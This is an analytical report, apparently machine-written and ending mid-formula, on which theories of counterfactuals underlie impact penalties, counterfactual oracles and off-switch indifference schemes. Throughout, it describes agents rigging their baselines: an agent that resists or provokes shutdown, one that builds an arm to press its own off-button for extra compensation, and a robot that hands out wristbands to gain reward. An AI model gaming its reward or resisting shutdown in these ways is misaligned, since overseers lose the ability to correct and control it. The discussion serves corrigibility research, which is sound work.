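# Which counterfactual semantics impact measures, counterfactual oracles and off-switch designs presuppose

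## What the proposals ask for and what they need from the answer

In AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, some proposals make an AI's score depend on how things would have gone without the AI, or if nobody had read its answer, or if nobody had pressed its off-switch. The designer writes a rule about this unrealised course of events rather than listing everything the AI must leave alone. Philosophers call sentences about what would have happened counterfactuals, and since the 1940s they have argued over what makes them true and whether anything precise does. Anyone judging one of these designs therefore needs to know which account of counterfactuals it relies on and how much imprecision that account brings with it.

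### Three designs with a "would have" in them

An impact penalty should stop an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an AI agent that must get from one point to another as quickly as it can, with a vase on the shortest path. A penalty that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline, the alternative course of events used for comparison, should make the detour around the vase worthwhile. One baseline the paper examines is the state of the world "if the agent had done nothing for the duration of the episode", where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

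A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, and it answers as though nobody will read what it writes. This is meant to address the risk that a clever enough system could use its answers to manipulate its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose occasionally, at random, hiding the answer from everyone while an automatic system scores it against what later happens. They call this an erasure event, and the oracle is rewarded only when one occurs. Its best answer is therefore a forecast for "a counterfactual world where nobody ever saw the Oracles prediction".

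The remaining design concerns the off-switch. An AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then achieve less of that goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a scheme that compensates the agent with extra utility, the measure of how well it achieves its goal. The compensation covers what the agent "would have achieved if the shutdown button were not pressed". If the compensation is too small, the agent will make some effort to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent gains from a shutdown and might deliberately cause harm to provoke one. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), where the switch is a detonator controlled by a human.

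### What a counterfactual is

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". The "if" part is its antecedent. Indicative conditionals look similar but behave differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows this with the usual pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination, taken from a 1970 paper by Adams. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, since it would have taken a second assassin standing by. When we evaluate the indicative, we hold fixed the known fact that Kennedy was killed, whereas when we evaluate the counterfactual, we give up that fact along with the fact that Oswald shot him.

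The same gap can arise inside a safety design. Suppose people tend to press an AI's off-switch on days when things are going badly. Then the fact that nobody pressed it today is evidence that today went well, and the indicative "if nobody pressed it, the AI did well" is true. But if people had not pressed it on a bad day, the day would presumably still have been bad.

Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. A doctor may argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now. The oracle's antecedent is likewise true whenever an erasure event happens. A counterfactual can also be about the future. "If the agent were to stop now, what would happen?" has the same grammar as the past-tense version, and a designer who wants to compute the answer faces most of the same choices. However, *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel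 2023), a review of proposals for limiting impact, reserves "counterfactual reasoning" for past events and calls the forward-looking kind causal reasoning.

### The match and Caesar

In 1947, Nelson Goodman used an unstruck match to pose the problem of which facts to carry over into an imagined case. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given oxygen in the room, a dry match, not too much wind, enough friction, and so on without any obvious end. We cannot carry over every actual fact except that the match was not struck, because one of those facts is that it did not light. Goodman suggested carrying over the facts that are "cotenable" with the striking. Defining these as the facts that would still hold if someone struck the match makes the account circular, because that definition is itself a counterfactual. Adding to the antecedent can also reverse the verdict,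 since the match would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen.

The match example is easy to underrate because nobody seriously doubts the answer. People agree that the oxygen should be held fixed without having a rule that tells them so, but a programmer needs that rule.

People disagree about what Caesar would have done had he been in charge in the Korean War, an example Quine gave in 1960. In a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, one would say he would have used the atom bomb, and in a conversation about his equipment, that he would have used catapults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pair as evidence that context limits which possibilities a speaker has in mind, and most current theories include some form of this context dependence. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (Corrêa and de Oliveira, 2022) reports that Quine drew a harsher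 conclusion, that counterfactuals reflect the speaker's imagination and purpose and do not describe the world. If Quine is right, an impact penalty measures a distance from somebody's purposes. That would be uncomfortable, though perhaps acceptable if the purposes are the designer's and the designer has written them down.

### Four troubles under one word

"Counterfactuals are vague" can be a complaint about at least four things, and each has its own remedy.

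An expression is vague in the strict sense if it has borderline cases that no further information would settle. A robot standing in a doorway with its motors straining to hold a crate in the air is a borderline case of "doing nothing", because we could know everything about the motors and still not know whether the phrase applies. Someone has to stipulate an answer, and Krakovna and colleagues do so by including in their formal model a null action, or no-op, which by definition has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. This removes the vagueness within the model, but a robot that takes the null action while holding the crate will still drop it.

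Dependence on context is a less serious complaint. A sentence can be exact once we know the conversation it belongs to, just as "it's raining" is exact once we know where the speaker is. The Caesar pair mostly has this problem, which we can fix by stating in the sentence whether Caesar commands in Korea with a modern general's knowledge of weapons or with his own.

Chance is a separate case. Suppose we ask whether a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads. Even if the words and context are clear and every fact about the coin is available, the best answer is "one chance in two". Philosophers disagree about the sentence "it would have landed heads". David Lewis counts both it and the matching sentence about tails as false, while Robert Stalnaker holds that one or the other is true. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis gives the decay of an atom as an example of a probability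 that applies to a single event and does not merely measure somebody's confidence.

How a safety design treats chance can matter a lot. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. It serves him apricots instead of biscuits, which is partly why he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. They think this should not count as a large impact, since any small thing could have tipped such a close vote, and they measure impact by what someone could have predicted. In choosing that measure they decided how to treat chance, which clarifying the word "impact" would not have settled.

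The last problem is ignorance. If somebody tosses a coin and covers it with a hand, it has already landed one way or the other, but the people around the table don't know which until they look. In an AI design, the possibility of looking is a hazard. Armstrong wanted the random event in the off-switch proposal to be something like a quantum measurement, and advised against relying on "a probabilistic measure of ignorance". An agent that investigates can end its ignorance before the event, which changes the probability and may break a scheme that assumed it was constant.

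### Terms for acting step by step

The designs come from a branch of AI that models decisions as a sequence, and this report uses several of its terms. An agent repeatedly receives an observation and then takes an action. A history is the record of observations and actions up to some point. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or probabilities for several actions, for each history. The state is the condition of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, which the agent might not see in full.

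A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares policies by expected value, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5, although it never pays 5.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the world reached the current state. An MDP usually also has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

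The transition function matters here because it supplies ready-made conditionals. It gives probabilities for what follows every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes. To find out what would have happened had the agent done nothing, one replaces the agent's actions with the null action and runs the model forward. Goodman's question about the background facts does not arise, because whoever built the model has already answered it, perhaps unknowingly.

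### Writing out a hidden counterfactual

A "would have" clause in a design is shorthand. Five steps turn it into something one could compute.

1. Name the antecedent. "The AI does nothing" has at least two meanings in the literature. For Krakovna and colleagues the agent is running and takes the null action every time. For Armstrong and Levinstein nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on, because the start-up signal fails to get through a wire. Those are different events with different sequels: people who find that their AI has not started will probably try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein themselves point out.

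2. Fix the moment at which the alternative departs from actuality. The agent might do nothing from the beginning of the episode, or it might act as it really did until a moment ago and do nothing only then. Krakovna and colleagues examine both baselines and find that they reward different behaviour.

3. State what stays fixed. Everything before the departure is the natural candidate. Armstrong builds this in by grouping possible worlds that share one history up to a chance event and differ only from there on. Facts after the departure are harder, since the antecedent influences some of them and leaves others alone.

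4. Decide what happens to chance. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, show the options plainly because they work in a simulator. There, all the randomness comes from a single number, the random seed, and everything else follows from it by fixed rules. They can rewind a run, change something at the second step and let it go forward with the same seed, so that every random influence acts as it did before. Or they can draw a new seed, and the dice fall afresh.

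5. Say what to read off at the end. An ordinary counterfactual delivers a truth value. The impact penalty of Krakovna and colleagues needs a state, that of Armstrong and Levinstein a probability distribution over ways the world might be, and the oracle an expected value.

The steps also apply to an invented contract with no AI in it. An electricity company promises a bakery that whenever it cuts the power for a day, it will pay the profit the bakery would have made had the power stayed on. At five one Saturday morning, an engineer disconnects the whole street to repair a transformer. It rains all day. The company had put notices through every door on Friday, and half of the bakery's regular customers made plans to be elsewhere. According to the bakery's books, a normal Saturday brings in 400 when it is dry and 200 when it is wet, and dry and wet Saturdays are about equally common.

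The parties first have to settle whether the antecedent is that the power stays on in the bakery alone or in the whole street. If only the bakery had power, it might have had its best Saturday in years, because its neighbours couldn't use their kettles. Suppose the parties agree on the whole street.

The answer also depends on when the alternative departs from what actually happened. If it begins at five on Saturday morning, the notices have already gone out, half of the customers are away, and on a wet day the bakery would have made 100. If it begins on Friday, before the notices, the customers are at home and the bakery would have made 200. The company will say, correctly, that the Saturday version changes less of what actually happened, and the baker will say, also correctly, that the notices were part of the power cut.

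It seems safe to hold fixed the rain and the price of flour, but not the long queue at a rival bakery that Saturday, because people joined it only after finding this bakery dark. A workable rule is to hold fixed whatever the power cut did not influence, which requires some knowledge of causes.

The answers also depend on how chance is treated. They are 100 and 200 if the actual rain is held fixed, and 150 and 300 if they are averaged over the weather as it might have been. A claims adjuster would probably hold the rain fixed, while an actuary setting a standard daily rate in advance would average.

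The answer is a sum of money, and so far there are four candidates: 100, 150, 200 and 300. The parties know all the facts, including the weather, the books, the notices and the time of the cut, but the sentence in the contract still doesn't determine which sum is correct.

### What a design needs from its clause

From here on, this report applies five tests to each clause. The clause must yield a number, yield only one, have a value for every policy the agent might choose, and give the agent no incentive to shift the baseline. If possible, someone should also be able to check the answer.

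The proposals need a number because agents rank policies by expected value, and a verdict of true or false gives them nothing to add or subtract. This is already a problem for theories of counterfactuals that stop at truth values. The proposals also need only one number, which is the problem in the bakery example. Someone has to choose among the four sums before the agent starts work, or the choice will depend on whatever the code happens to do.

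The counterfactual must have a value for every policy, and some formulas fail to give one. Suppose the electricity company replaces the "would have" with a formula under which it pays, for each Saturday without power, the average profit on that month's Saturdays with power. If no Saturday that month had power, the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong warns of the same division in an agent that works out ahead of time that one outcome of the random event has become impossible. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid it by sending the AI's start-up signal through an unstable gas, so that there is always a tiny probability that the AI stays off and the comparison is always defined.

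A clause can pass all five tests and still compare the agent with the wrong thing. Naiff and Goel mention a self-driving car entering a curve, where doing nothing means a crash. The baseline is well defined there, but it makes the crash the standard of comparison.

The lawyers' formula has a worse defect than the empty month. A baker who can get at the street's fuse box could trip it on wet Saturdays only. Every Saturday with power would then be dry, so the average would be 400, and the company would pay 400 for each wet day that would have brought in 200. The baker would make 400 a week on average instead of 300, without selling any more bread. Soares and colleagues found the same flaw in their off-switch scheme. Their agent gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the compensation for a shutdown equals what the agent expects in the cases where nobody presses the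 button. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only cases without a shutdown are heads, so the compensation rises to 10, and so does the expected value of the plan.

The test can be stated with a definition from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An event is unriggable if, after any history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise. In their example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door. It later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear one, so it gives wristbands to everybody. One repair makes the reward for serving depend on whether "the customer would have a wristband if we always checked for ID". The customer's age was settled before the robot did anything, so the robot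 cannot rig the answer, and it goes back to serving only people it believes to be adults. This repair is itself a counterfactual, which shows that a "would have" clause can prevent manipulation as well as invite it, depending on how the designer fills in the five steps.

The oracle's counterfactual is the easiest to check because its antecedent sometimes comes true. In an erasure event nobody reads the answer, and the automatic system can compare it with what happened. An impact penalty cannot be checked this way, because once the agent has acted, nobody can observe the world in which it did not. A simulator that can rewind offers a substitute, but the check then depends on how closely the simulator resembles the world.

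People can manage ordinary conversation without passing these tests because they can clear up problems as they arise. A listener who is unsure whether the speaker means Caesar's temper or his catapults can ask. Most purposes need only a rough answer, so the baker and the company can settle on 200. A judge who hears about the fuse box will dismiss the claim, whatever result the formula gives.

An objective that an agent optimises has none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them in. The designer fixes the rule, and the agent then searches a possibly enormous number of policies for the one with the highest total. A policy that exploits a mistake in the baseline scores higher, so the search tends to select it, and the mistakes do not average out as they might if policies were chosen at random. In the coin case, the English description of the compensation is the same before and after the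 agent builds its arm, and no listener would have thought to question it. Soares and colleagues suggest that using counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might remove the fault, which means that the formula they tested did not compute the "would have" in their description of it.

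## Testing the closest-world theories

Soares and colleagues averaged over the cases in which nobody pressed the button, but we cannot learn from that average how each case would have gone without the press. Most philosophers answer that question using possible worlds, which are complete ways history could have gone. They take the worlds where the antecedent is true, keep the ones that otherwise differ least from ours, and check whether the consequent holds there. Hájek calls this approach the orthodoxy and argues against it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*. A designer who adopts the approach has to be able to find the closest world and get a number out of it.

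### One closest world or several

According to Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where A holds and C does not. In most cases, this means that C holds at all of the A-worlds closest to ours. If A is impossible, the counterfactual is true by default.

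Closest-world theories handle Goodman's match correctly. In the closest worlds where I strike it, the room still has oxygen, so the match lights. If we add "in a room without oxygen" to the antecedent, the closest worlds that fit are more distant ones where the match doesn't light, so the two verdicts no longer conflict.

Stalnaker's version uses a selection function that takes a world and an antecedent and returns exactly one world. The counterfactual is true if C holds in that world. His theory and Lewis's give different results when worlds tie for closest. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French, or both Italian? Nothing seems to favour either. For Lewis, the French worlds and the Italian worlds tie, so "they would both have been French" and "they would both have been Italian" are both false. On Stalnaker's original theory,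 one of the two sentences has to be true, because the function returns a single world. He later treated the choice of world as arbitrary and called a counterfactual indeterminate when its truth depends on that choice.

Lewis (1981), in *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals*, argues that his theory and Stalnaker's differ less than they seem to. With finitely many worlds, a counterfactual is true on Lewis's theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's under every way of breaking ties between equally close worlds. If it is true under some ways of breaking them and false under others, Lewis calls it false and Stalnaker calls it indeterminate. A programmer, though, has to choose whether the program returns no answer or an arbitrary one when worlds tie.

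### Strict conditionals and premises

An older theory, which doesn't use closeness, treats a counterfactual as a strict conditional, true if C holds at every accessible A-world. The accessible worlds are those that count as possible in the conversation. If C holds at every accessible A-world, it also holds at every accessible world where both A and B hold. Suppose a runner says that she would have won the race as an Olympic athlete, and then that she would have lost it as an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. The two claims seem compatible, but on the strict theory they can't both be true in one context.

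Defenders of the theory reply that the second claim changes the context by making us take broken legs seriously. The pair sounds wrong in the opposite order, which is some evidence for this. But they still need to explain which broken-leg worlds become accessible, and why those where the other runners are snails do not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some answer that only the most similar broken-leg worlds become accessible, which relies on similarity again.

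The linguist Angelika Kratzer's premise semantics is closer to Goodman's account. It starts from a set of true propositions. If the antecedent A contradicts some of them, we drop just enough to make the rest consistent with A. The counterfactual is true if, for every way of doing this, C follows from A and the remaining propositions.

Whether a counterfactual is true depends on how we divide the facts into premises. Suppose an AI is on and a lamp in the same room is lit. If these are two separate premises, then supposing the AI off removes only the first, and the lamp would still have been lit. If they form a single premise, "the AI is on and the lamp is lit", then supposing the AI off removes both facts, and we can no longer conclude anything about the lamp.

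Lewis proved that premise semantics is equivalent to ordering semantics if the ordering can leave some pairs of worlds incomparable. One world counts as closer than another if it satisfies every premise the other satisfies and at least one more. This ordering gives the same verdicts as the premises, but it may be only partial, because two worlds can each satisfy a premise that the other violates, and then neither is closer. Lewis preferred to treat such gaps as indecision between several complete orderings.

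A designer who switches to premises therefore still has to decide which facts to hold fixed, but the decision becomes a list that one engineer can write down and another can criticise. That seems to me a considerable practical advantage over "overall similarity".

### Vague on purpose

Lewis accepted that similarity is vague. He left open how to weigh the respects in which worlds resemble each other and wrote, "I count that a virtue." Counterfactuals are vague, so a correct account of them should be vague in the same places. A theory that gave a definite answer about which weapons Caesar would have used in Korea, regardless of context, would be a bad theory of English. Kratzer objected that the similarity theory is also vague where our intuitions are fairly sharp.

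Even if Lewis is right about English, the defence is little help to a designer, who isn't trying to describe what speakers mean. An accurate account of a vague clause is also vague, so the designer still has to make the clause precise enough to implement.

Lewis's account of how people cope with the vagueness makes this worse. In an example he borrows, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. This second argument is backtracking, because it changes the past to explain how the antecedent came about. Lewis thinks each answer is right under its own way of resolving the vagueness. We ordinarily hold the past fixed, but when someone backtracks, cooperative listeners switch to a reading on which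 the conclusion could be true.

This kind of charitable interpretation is harmless between people. But an agent that can choose the interpretation has a reason to pick the one that gives it the most reward, so the designer has to choose first.

### Nixon's button and the dam

In 1975 Kit Fine found a case where ordinary similarity gives a wrong answer rather than a vague one. Suppose Nixon had a working button for launching a nuclear attack, he never pressed it, and there never will be a nuclear war. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But a world where he presses it and a wiring fault stops the signal is far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war, so if closeness is overall similarity, the counterfactual is false. Bennett points out in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that other conditionals with "big-difference consequents"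 raise the same problem.

An impact penalty is meant to measure big differences, so Fine's objection should apply to it too. This is an inference, since Fine's example had nothing to do with AI. Suppose an AI dams a river and floods a valley, and its penalty is the distance between the actual world and the closest world without that AI. In one world without the AI, the river runs free, the villages are still there, and thousands of people lead different lives. In another, an engineering firm built the same dam in the same place. The second world is much more similar to the actual one, so it becomes the baseline, and the penalty for flooding the valley is close to zero. A broken vase might still be penalized, because a world where someone else broke it could differ from the actual world as much as one where it is whole. The AI would then be penalized for small impacts but hardly at all for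 large ones.

Lewis answered Fine by giving up everyday similarity. He asked which similarity relation would produce the verdicts we already accept, and arrived at four considerations in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of those laws.
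4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

Lewis derived his similarity criteria by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the nuclear button, assuming deterministic laws. The first world is exactly like ours until shortly before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, which is a small miracle by our laws, and everything afterwards follows lawfully, including a nuclear war. The second world contains no miracle, so it must differ from ours throughout the past. The third is like the first but adds another small miracle, which stops the button's signal. This prevents the war, but the world afterwards matches ours only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprint is on the button and the click is on his tape recorder. In the fourth, an enormous miracle also removes the fingerprint, the recording, the memories and the light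 that left through the window, and the match becomes perfect again.

The first world is the closest under the four weights, as it should be. The second has too little perfect match with the actual world, the third needs an extra miracle to achieve only an imperfect resemblance, and the fourth breaks the laws on a huge scale.

The same ranking corrects the penalty in the dam case. Suppose the AI's start-up signal fails in a wire, which is one small miracle, and events then follow the laws of nature. If no firm was planning a dam, nobody builds one. Getting the dam back would require a second miracle, perhaps in the head of a minister who then commissions it, and would add only approximate similarity. So the baseline is the valley with its villages, and the penalty is large. If a firm was about to build the dam anyway, the baseline includes a dam, and the penalty is rightly small.

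The second weight creates a new difficulty, however. Hájek did not click his fingers last year. The later in the year we imagine him clicking them, the longer the imagined world matches the actual one perfectly. Lewis's weights therefore imply that if he had clicked his fingers last year, he would have done so at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve, and the same holds for everyone else who didn't click theirs.

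If the antecedent is "the AI did not finish the dam", the closest world is presumably one where it stopped just before the last load of concrete. The baseline then includes a nearly complete dam, so the penalty vanishes again, this time because of the weights that were meant to preserve it. Putting a time into the antecedent, such as "the AI did not start on 1 March", fixes this.

If the antecedent concerns a particular time, a designer may not need to compare whole worlds for similarity. Lewis also considered a simpler rule that keeps history exactly as it was until shortly before the antecedent, makes the antecedent true with no more change than necessary, and then lets events follow the actual laws. He rejected it because it cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about any particular time, and because it rules out time travel and similar cases by stipulation. Neither objection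 matters much for an impact penalty. The rule is also close to running a Markov decision process forward from the null action.

Another reason to prefer the plain rule is that a designer can stipulate the fixed past rather than derive it. Lewis wanted to derive it from his weights and from the claim that covering up an event takes a bigger miracle than starting one. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues from the behaviour of irreversible processes that this derivation fails in many ordinary cases.

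### The coin you didn't bet on

Lewis couldn't decide whether approximate similarity should have a little weight or none. An example from Sidney Morgenbesser supports giving it a little. Somebody invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" seems plainly true.

Suppose the toss is a matter of chance. Once you place the bet, the world differs from ours in many small ways, so from then on it matches ours at best approximately. The coin can land heads or tails without any further miracle. The heads-worlds are closer to ours only in that the coin actually landed heads, which is an approximate similarity. If that similarity counts for nothing, the heads-worlds and tails-worlds are equally close, and Lewis's theory makes the sentence false.

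Yet Lewis also knew of cases, from Pavel Tichý and Frank Jackson, that his theory seems to handle correctly only if approximate similarity has no weight. In one, a man always wears his hat when it rains and decides at random on dry days. It is raining, and he is wearing his hat. If it had been dry, he might or might not have been wearing it, and the fact that he is wearing it now shouldn't count as a reason to think he would have been.

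The difference seems to be that your bet does not influence the coin, while the rain does influence the hat. The same rule settled the case of the rival bakery's queue, where we held fixed whatever the antecedent did not influence. Lewis could not easily use this rule, because he hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals and his account would have been circular. A designer isn't trying to explain causation, so she can use causal knowledge.

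The weights also have trouble with chance, because Lewis drew them up for a deterministic world. In a chancy world, Nixon's fingerprints and memories might all disappear by chance, without any miracle. Lewis later added that such a remarkable coincidence, which he called a quasi-miracle, also makes a world less similar to ours. Hájek objects with the example of a coin that nobody tosses. Suppose twenty heads in a row would be remarkable enough to count as a quasi-miracle, but nineteen would not. Lewis's revised theory then implies that if the coin had landed heads nineteen times, it would have landed tails on the twentieth toss, which is the gambler's fallacy. This is a serious defect for a design whose baseline depends on random events.

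### Adding up similarities

Morreau (2010), in *It Just Does Not Add Up*, doubts that there is any such thing as overall similarity to be vague about. His argument uses Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow asked how to turn many people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. Morreau puts respects of similarity in place of the voters and worlds in place of the options. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, who make the same application, list four conditions that a reasonable method should meet:

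- If one world is closer than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- The overall comparison of two worlds depends only on how the various respects rank those two.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- No single respect is a dictator, meaning that it always prevails whatever the others show.

With three or more worlds, no method meets all four. Majority rule, for example, can fail to pick a closest world. Suppose we compare three worlds by their air, water and buildings. Air ranks the worlds 1, 2, 3 from closest to furthest, water ranks them 2, 3, 1, and buildings rank them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three respects put world 1 ahead of world 2, two put 2 ahead of 3, and two put 3 ahead of 1, so no world is closest.

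Lewis's four weights escape Arrow's theorem if we read them as strict priorities, because avoidance of big miracles is then a dictator. Kroedel and Huber doubt that this would work for counterfactuals in general, and instead drop the theorem's assumption that each respect of similarity only orders worlds. They give each world a whole-number rank in each respect, which measures how far it is from ours, and its overall rank is a weighted sum of these.

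In their example, a department hires on publications alone. Alice has a book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has a book and no articles. Alice gets the job, and had she declined, Brenda would have got it. Now suppose that Alice and Brenda have only two articles each. Had Alice declined, the offer would have gone to Charlotte. In both cases Charlotte is closer to Alice on books and Brenda is closer on articles, so a method that uses only this order must treat the two cases alike. A weighted sum gets both verdicts right if an article counts as 1 and a book as anything from 3 to 39.

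I think the reply works, but suppose Alice and Brenda have ten articles each. If a book counts as 5, Brenda is next in line, and if it counts as 20, Charlotte is. Both values fit the two verdicts we were sure of. Morreau takes difficulties like this to show that different respects of similarity have no common measure. Kroedel and Huber attribute them to ordinary vagueness and point out that some trade-offs are clear. If a man gained a hundred kilos, for example, cooling down by one degree would not make him as similar to you as he was before. For someone writing an impact penalty, this dispute matters less than the range of possible values for a book, from 3 to 39, because even if similarities can be added up, someone has to choose how much each respect counts.

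Corrêa and de Oliveira try to avoid setting one by hand. They encode the state of the agent's surroundings as a string of zeros and ones and treat the environment as a computer program that produces such strings. The closest alternative state is the one that the shortest program would produce. The length of the shortest program is well defined, but no general procedure can compute it. People must also decide what goes into the string, and the proposal leaves out Mars and the other side of the city. A short program also need not reflect what people care about, since a few altered digits could represent a scratch on a wall or a death.

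*Distance Functions are Hard*, a 2019 post on an AI safety forum, warns against this line of research and mentions low-impact agents as one example. It argues that the distance people want is probably "inherently value-laden", so defining it is as hard as telling an AI what we value. That may be too pessimistic for a narrow task, where a designer might get by with a crude list of things to leave alone. But it does seem right about a general-purpose measure, since whether a world with a dam is further from the actual world than one with a thousand broken vases depends partly on how much dams and vases matter.

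### From truth values to numbers

Even a precise ordering would give only truth values. For a fair coin that nobody flips, the probability that it would have landed heads if flipped is surely one half. On the strict theory it is 0, because some accessible flips land tails, which makes the conditional certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an open problem for the theory's defenders. Lewis's theory also gives 0 if the heads-worlds and tails-worlds tie.

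One could try to obtain a reward by finding the number x for which "the agent would have earned x" is true. If the reward differs among the closest worlds, no such x exists on Lewis's theory. On Stalnaker's theory exactly one does, but it comes from an arbitrarily chosen world.

A better method is imaging, which Lewis introduced in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). We start by assigning a probability to each way the world might actually be. We then move each world's whole probability to the closest world where the antecedent A holds, and worlds where A already holds keep theirs. The new probability of C equals the old probability that Stalnaker's conditional "if A, C" is true, because each world's original probability counts toward both probabilities exactly when C holds at its closest A-world.

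Suppose people mostly press an AI's off-switch on bad days, and we want its expected reward if nobody had pressed it. There are three possible worlds:

| World | Probability | Reward | Probability after imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad day, button pressed | 0.5 | – | 0 |
| Bad day, not pressed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Good day, not pressed | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 |

If we hold the past fixed, the second world is the closest unpressed world to the first, since the day was already going badly. The first world's probability of 0.5 therefore moves to the second, which ends up with 0.6. The expected reward is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2.

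But somebody might backtrack and reason that people would have left the button alone only on a good day. The 0.5 then goes to the third world, and the expected reward is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. If the two unpressed worlds are judged equally close, the 0.5 is split between them and the expected reward is 7.2. Imaging calculates the expected reward from the closeness ordering, so a vague ordering gives a range of values, here from 5.2 to 9.2.

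In the coin example, we also have to divide the unflipped world's probability between heads and tails, and similarity gives us no reason to divide it equally. We do so anyway because we know the coin's chances, which is why Hájek would drop similarity and work with chances directly.

### The five tests

| Theory | A number | Only one | Defined for every policy | No incentive to shift the baseline | Checkable |
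|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conditional | No | No | Only if some accessible world fits | No protection | Can only be refuted |
| Closest worlds by overall similarity | No | No | Yes | Fails | When the antecedent comes true |
| Closest worlds by the 1979 weights | No | Not quite | Yes | Partly | When the antecedent comes true |
| Imaging with the 1979 weights | Yes | Not quite | Yes | Partly | When the antecedent comes true |

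The second row also covers premise semantics, unless someone writes the premises down in full. It covers Stalnaker's theory as well, although that theory can produce a number if we accept an arbitrary choice of world.

Imaging does well on the third test because, unlike the lawyers' formula, it never divides by the probability of the antecedent. Even if the agent makes sure that the antecedent is false, every world still has a closest world where it is true, as long as the antecedent is possible and no worlds tie for closest.

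It also handles the case of the baker with the fuse box. If he trips the fuse on a wet Saturday, the closest Saturday with power is also wet, so he collects 200 and gains nothing. This depends on holding the past fixed, which protects the baseline only from what happens after the departure. If the comparison starts at five on Saturday morning, the electricity company can still lower its bill by delivering notices on Friday.

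Lewis and Stalnaker both hold that the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. So when the antecedent is true, the closest antecedent-world is the actual one, and we can check whether the consequent holds. An erasure event allows this check for a counterfactual oracle by making the antecedent true. Under the strict theory, the same observation could refute the conditional but never establish it, because the consequent must also hold in every other accessible world where the antecedent is true.

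## Testing conditional probability and causal intervention

Ranking worlds by similarity gave no way to divide probability between heads and tails for an untossed coin. Two other approaches handle chance better because they don't rank worlds. The first uses the conditional probability of the consequent given the antecedent, as it stood before the antecedent turned out false. The second intervenes in a causal model to make the antecedent true, then works out the effects. The two approaches agree in only some cases, and a designer needs to know which ones.

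### From credence to chance

Ernest Adams, who supplied the Oswald sentences, based his account of counterfactuals on his account of indicatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is assertable in proportion to P₀(C|A), where P₀ is the speaker's degree of belief before learning that A was false. On the morning of the assassination, someone who knew of no conspiracy would have thought it very unlikely that anyone would kill Kennedy if Oswald didn't, so the counterfactual has low assertability. The indicative depends instead on the speaker's present degree of belief, which takes into account that somebody killed Kennedy.

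Conditional probability suits a designer better than a theory that only classes conditionals as true or false, because it gives a number. Adams thought that conditionals have no truth conditions at all. Linguists find that awkward, since they usually build the meaning of a long sentence from the truth conditions of its parts, but an agent can compare policies without truth conditions.

The dependence on a speaker's credences is a more serious problem. Suppose an engineer believed until Friday that a rocket's engine was sound, then learned in a single phone call that the launch had been cancelled and that the engine had been cracked for several weeks. Her credences before the call strongly support "if we had launched, the rocket would have reached orbit", but the crack would have made it blow up. An AI can also change its own credences by investigating, which is the problem Armstrong raised.

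Philosophers of science tend to use objective chance instead, a probability that belongs to the event whatever anyone believes about it. On this analysis, "if A had been the case, the chance of C would have been x" is true exactly when

ch_t(C|A) = x,

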